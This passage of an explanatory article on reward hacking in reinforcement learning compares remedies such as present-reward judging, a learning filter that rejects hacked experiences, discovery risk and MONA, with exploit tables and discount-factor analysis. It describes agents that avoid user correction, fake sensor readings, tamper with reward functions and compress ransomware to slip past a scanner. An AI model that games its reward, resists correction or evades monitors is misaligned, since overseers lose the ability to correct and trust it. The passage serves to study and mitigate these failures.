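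The first version can create a new delayed exploit. Suppose the agent can avoid the user's correction by spending five steps without reward. Measured by its present reward function, it would then earn 1 point per step, whereas accepting the correction would earn it 0.5 points per step, starting immediately. Avoiding the user is worthwhile when γ is above 0.871, an effective horizon of about 8 steps. The second version removes this incentive, but it also gives the agent no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally behave like the second version.

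The results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices. For example, if other people or machines could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The remedy also doesn't address the mirror, because the present reward program would reward the false count just as a later one would.

### Filtering what the agent learns from

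Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turn the idea into a practical training method. The agent first learns from data that contain no hacks. From these data it builds a model that predicts rewards and an estimate of the value of each action. After that, the method checks each new experience before the agent can learn from it:

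1. If the reward is close to the prediction, the agent stores the experience and learns from it as usual.
2. If the reward is surprising, the method trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It runs both copies for n steps and scores them by the agent's present reward predictions, plus the estimated value of where each copy ends up.
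4. If the copy trained on the new experience scores lower, the method discards the experience and resets the environment.

In the warehouse, the steps in which the agent pushes the mirror would pass the check, because a reward of zero would not be surprising. The first double count would trigger a comparison between a copy of the agent that learned from it and a copy that didn't. The copy that learned from it would spend time on the mirror and deliver fewer boxes. It would score lower under the present reward model, which predicts one point per box, so the agent would never learn that moving the mirror increases its reward.

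The researchers tested the method in four gridworlds and on three simulated robots.

| Environment | Exploit |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | Press a cell that pays 5 points, using moves that push a box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | Take a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Step on a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Flip a switch so that rocks earn 10 points instead of losing 1 |
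| Reacher | Hold a robot arm in one small region for 15 steps to get 50 points |
| Ant | Run with hard impacts that trigger a false sensor bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Run with the front of the body so low that a speed sensor fails |

Agents trained the ordinary way learned to hack, while agents trained with the new method performed about as well in all seven environments as an agent trained on the intended reward. These results are averages over ten runs. On the simulated robots, training with the new method took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

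Reacher is the clearest case of a delayed exploit. At γ = 0.99, the bonus is worth about 43 points at the start of the 15 steps, so the setup is worthwhile unless the arm loses more than about 3 points per step. Random movement rarely finds the bonus. The ordinary agent discovered it when the target happened to lie inside the region, where doing the intended task also completed the setup without losing reward. Opryshko and colleagues report that their method filtered out these experiences.

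Much of the protection comes from the early data. Without that data, the method did no better than ordinary training. A simpler method, which used the early data but froze the reward model and had no filter, matched the agent trained on the intended reward in five of the seven environments. It failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where the filter kept performance high. But the filter won't reject the wrong behaviour if the reward model has already learned to value it.

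Tomato Watering shows the same weakness as the mirror example. The filter worked there only because the researchers gave it a model of the environment that tracked which tomatoes were really watered. A designer with such a model of the warehouse would already know how many boxes were in the chute.

### Whether present-reward judging works at every horizon

In theory, the second version of the remedy removes the incentive to alter the reward function whatever the planning horizon, as long as its assumptions hold. The practical method is less certain to do this because it relies on estimates.

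Unlike MONA, the filter needs to look far ahead. In early experiments, the honest copy sometimes had to cross several low-reward states before reaching a good one, while the hacking copy stayed where it was and scored higher. Increasing n, the number of steps in the comparison, solved the problem.

Errors in the reward model also add up over a long horizon. If each predicted reward can differ from the intended reward by up to ε, and n is large, the estimate of a policy's total value can be wrong by up to about ε/(1−γ). Opryshko and colleagues prove that the filter rejects an experience if learning from it would lower the intended return by more than twice the maximum error. The table shows what this means for ε = 0.01.

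| γ | Loss needed to guarantee rejection | Total loss from an exploit that costs 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 20 | 100 |

The guarantee covers the lasting exploit at all three discount factors because the exploit's harm grows with γ as fast as the possible error does. One-time harm doesn't grow, so an immediate loss of 5 points would be covered at γ = 0.95 and 0.99 but not at 0.999. In practice the errors in the two scores partly cancel, so the filter may do better than the guarantee. But the guarantee requires accurate predictions in the states the exploit leads to, and the early data may not include similar states.

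Exploits with small gains can also go unchecked. To save computing time, the gridworld experiments compared copies only when the reward differed from the prediction by at least 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. An exploit that raised the reward from 0.5 to 0.54 would not trigger a comparison. If its setup took ten steps and earned nothing, the exploit would become worthwhile at an effective horizon of about 130 steps. A designer can set the threshold to zero, but this requires many more comparisons.

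The experiments used γ = 0.95 in the gridworlds and γ = 0.99 for the robots, which give effective horizons of 20 and 100 steps. They didn't vary the horizon within an environment, so they don't show whether the method would still work when distant rewards count for much more.

### Raising the chance of discovery

By the earlier formula for discovery risk, an exploit that people can discover from the first setup step onwards can't be worthwhile at any γ below 1 if p is above

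1 − (c/(c+g))^(1/k)

To deter an exploit that doubles the agent's reward after an unrewarded setup, the chance of discovery at each step, p, has to be about 21% if the setup takes three steps, 6.7% if it takes ten and 0.7% if it takes a hundred. Long setups are therefore the easiest to deter, provided that every step carries the same risk and the agent goes back to earning the honest reward once it is discovered.

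However, training can lower p. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware. A scanner on outgoing code catches it, and the developer adds the scanner's verdict to the reward. Ordinary training might then teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. If p falls to zero, the break-even point returns to its original value. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a MONA agent wouldn't learn to do this, because compressing the code wouldn't earn it more approval.

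### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | What it changes | With a longer γ or episode | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | Replaces later rewards with approval | Later rewards still don't count | Single-step hacks, and setups that the overseer likes or that cost nothing |
| M-step training | Limits how many later rewards count | Holds if M stays below the break-even point | Exploits with a shorter setup than expected |
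| Reward cap | Lowers g | Fails for a lasting exploit if any gain remains | Exploits that earn rewards of ordinary size |
| Alarm penalty | Raises the setup cost | Holds if the penalty grows too | Ways past the alarms that carry almost no risk |
| Judging by the present reward function | Removes the gain from altering that function | Holds in theory | False sensor readings and, in one version, resistance to correction |
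| Modification-Considering Value Learning | Keeps the agent from learning about the gain | Untested above γ = 0.99 | Errors in the reward model and gains too small to trigger a check |
| More discovery | Raises p | Holds if p is high enough | Exploits that learn to evade the monitor |
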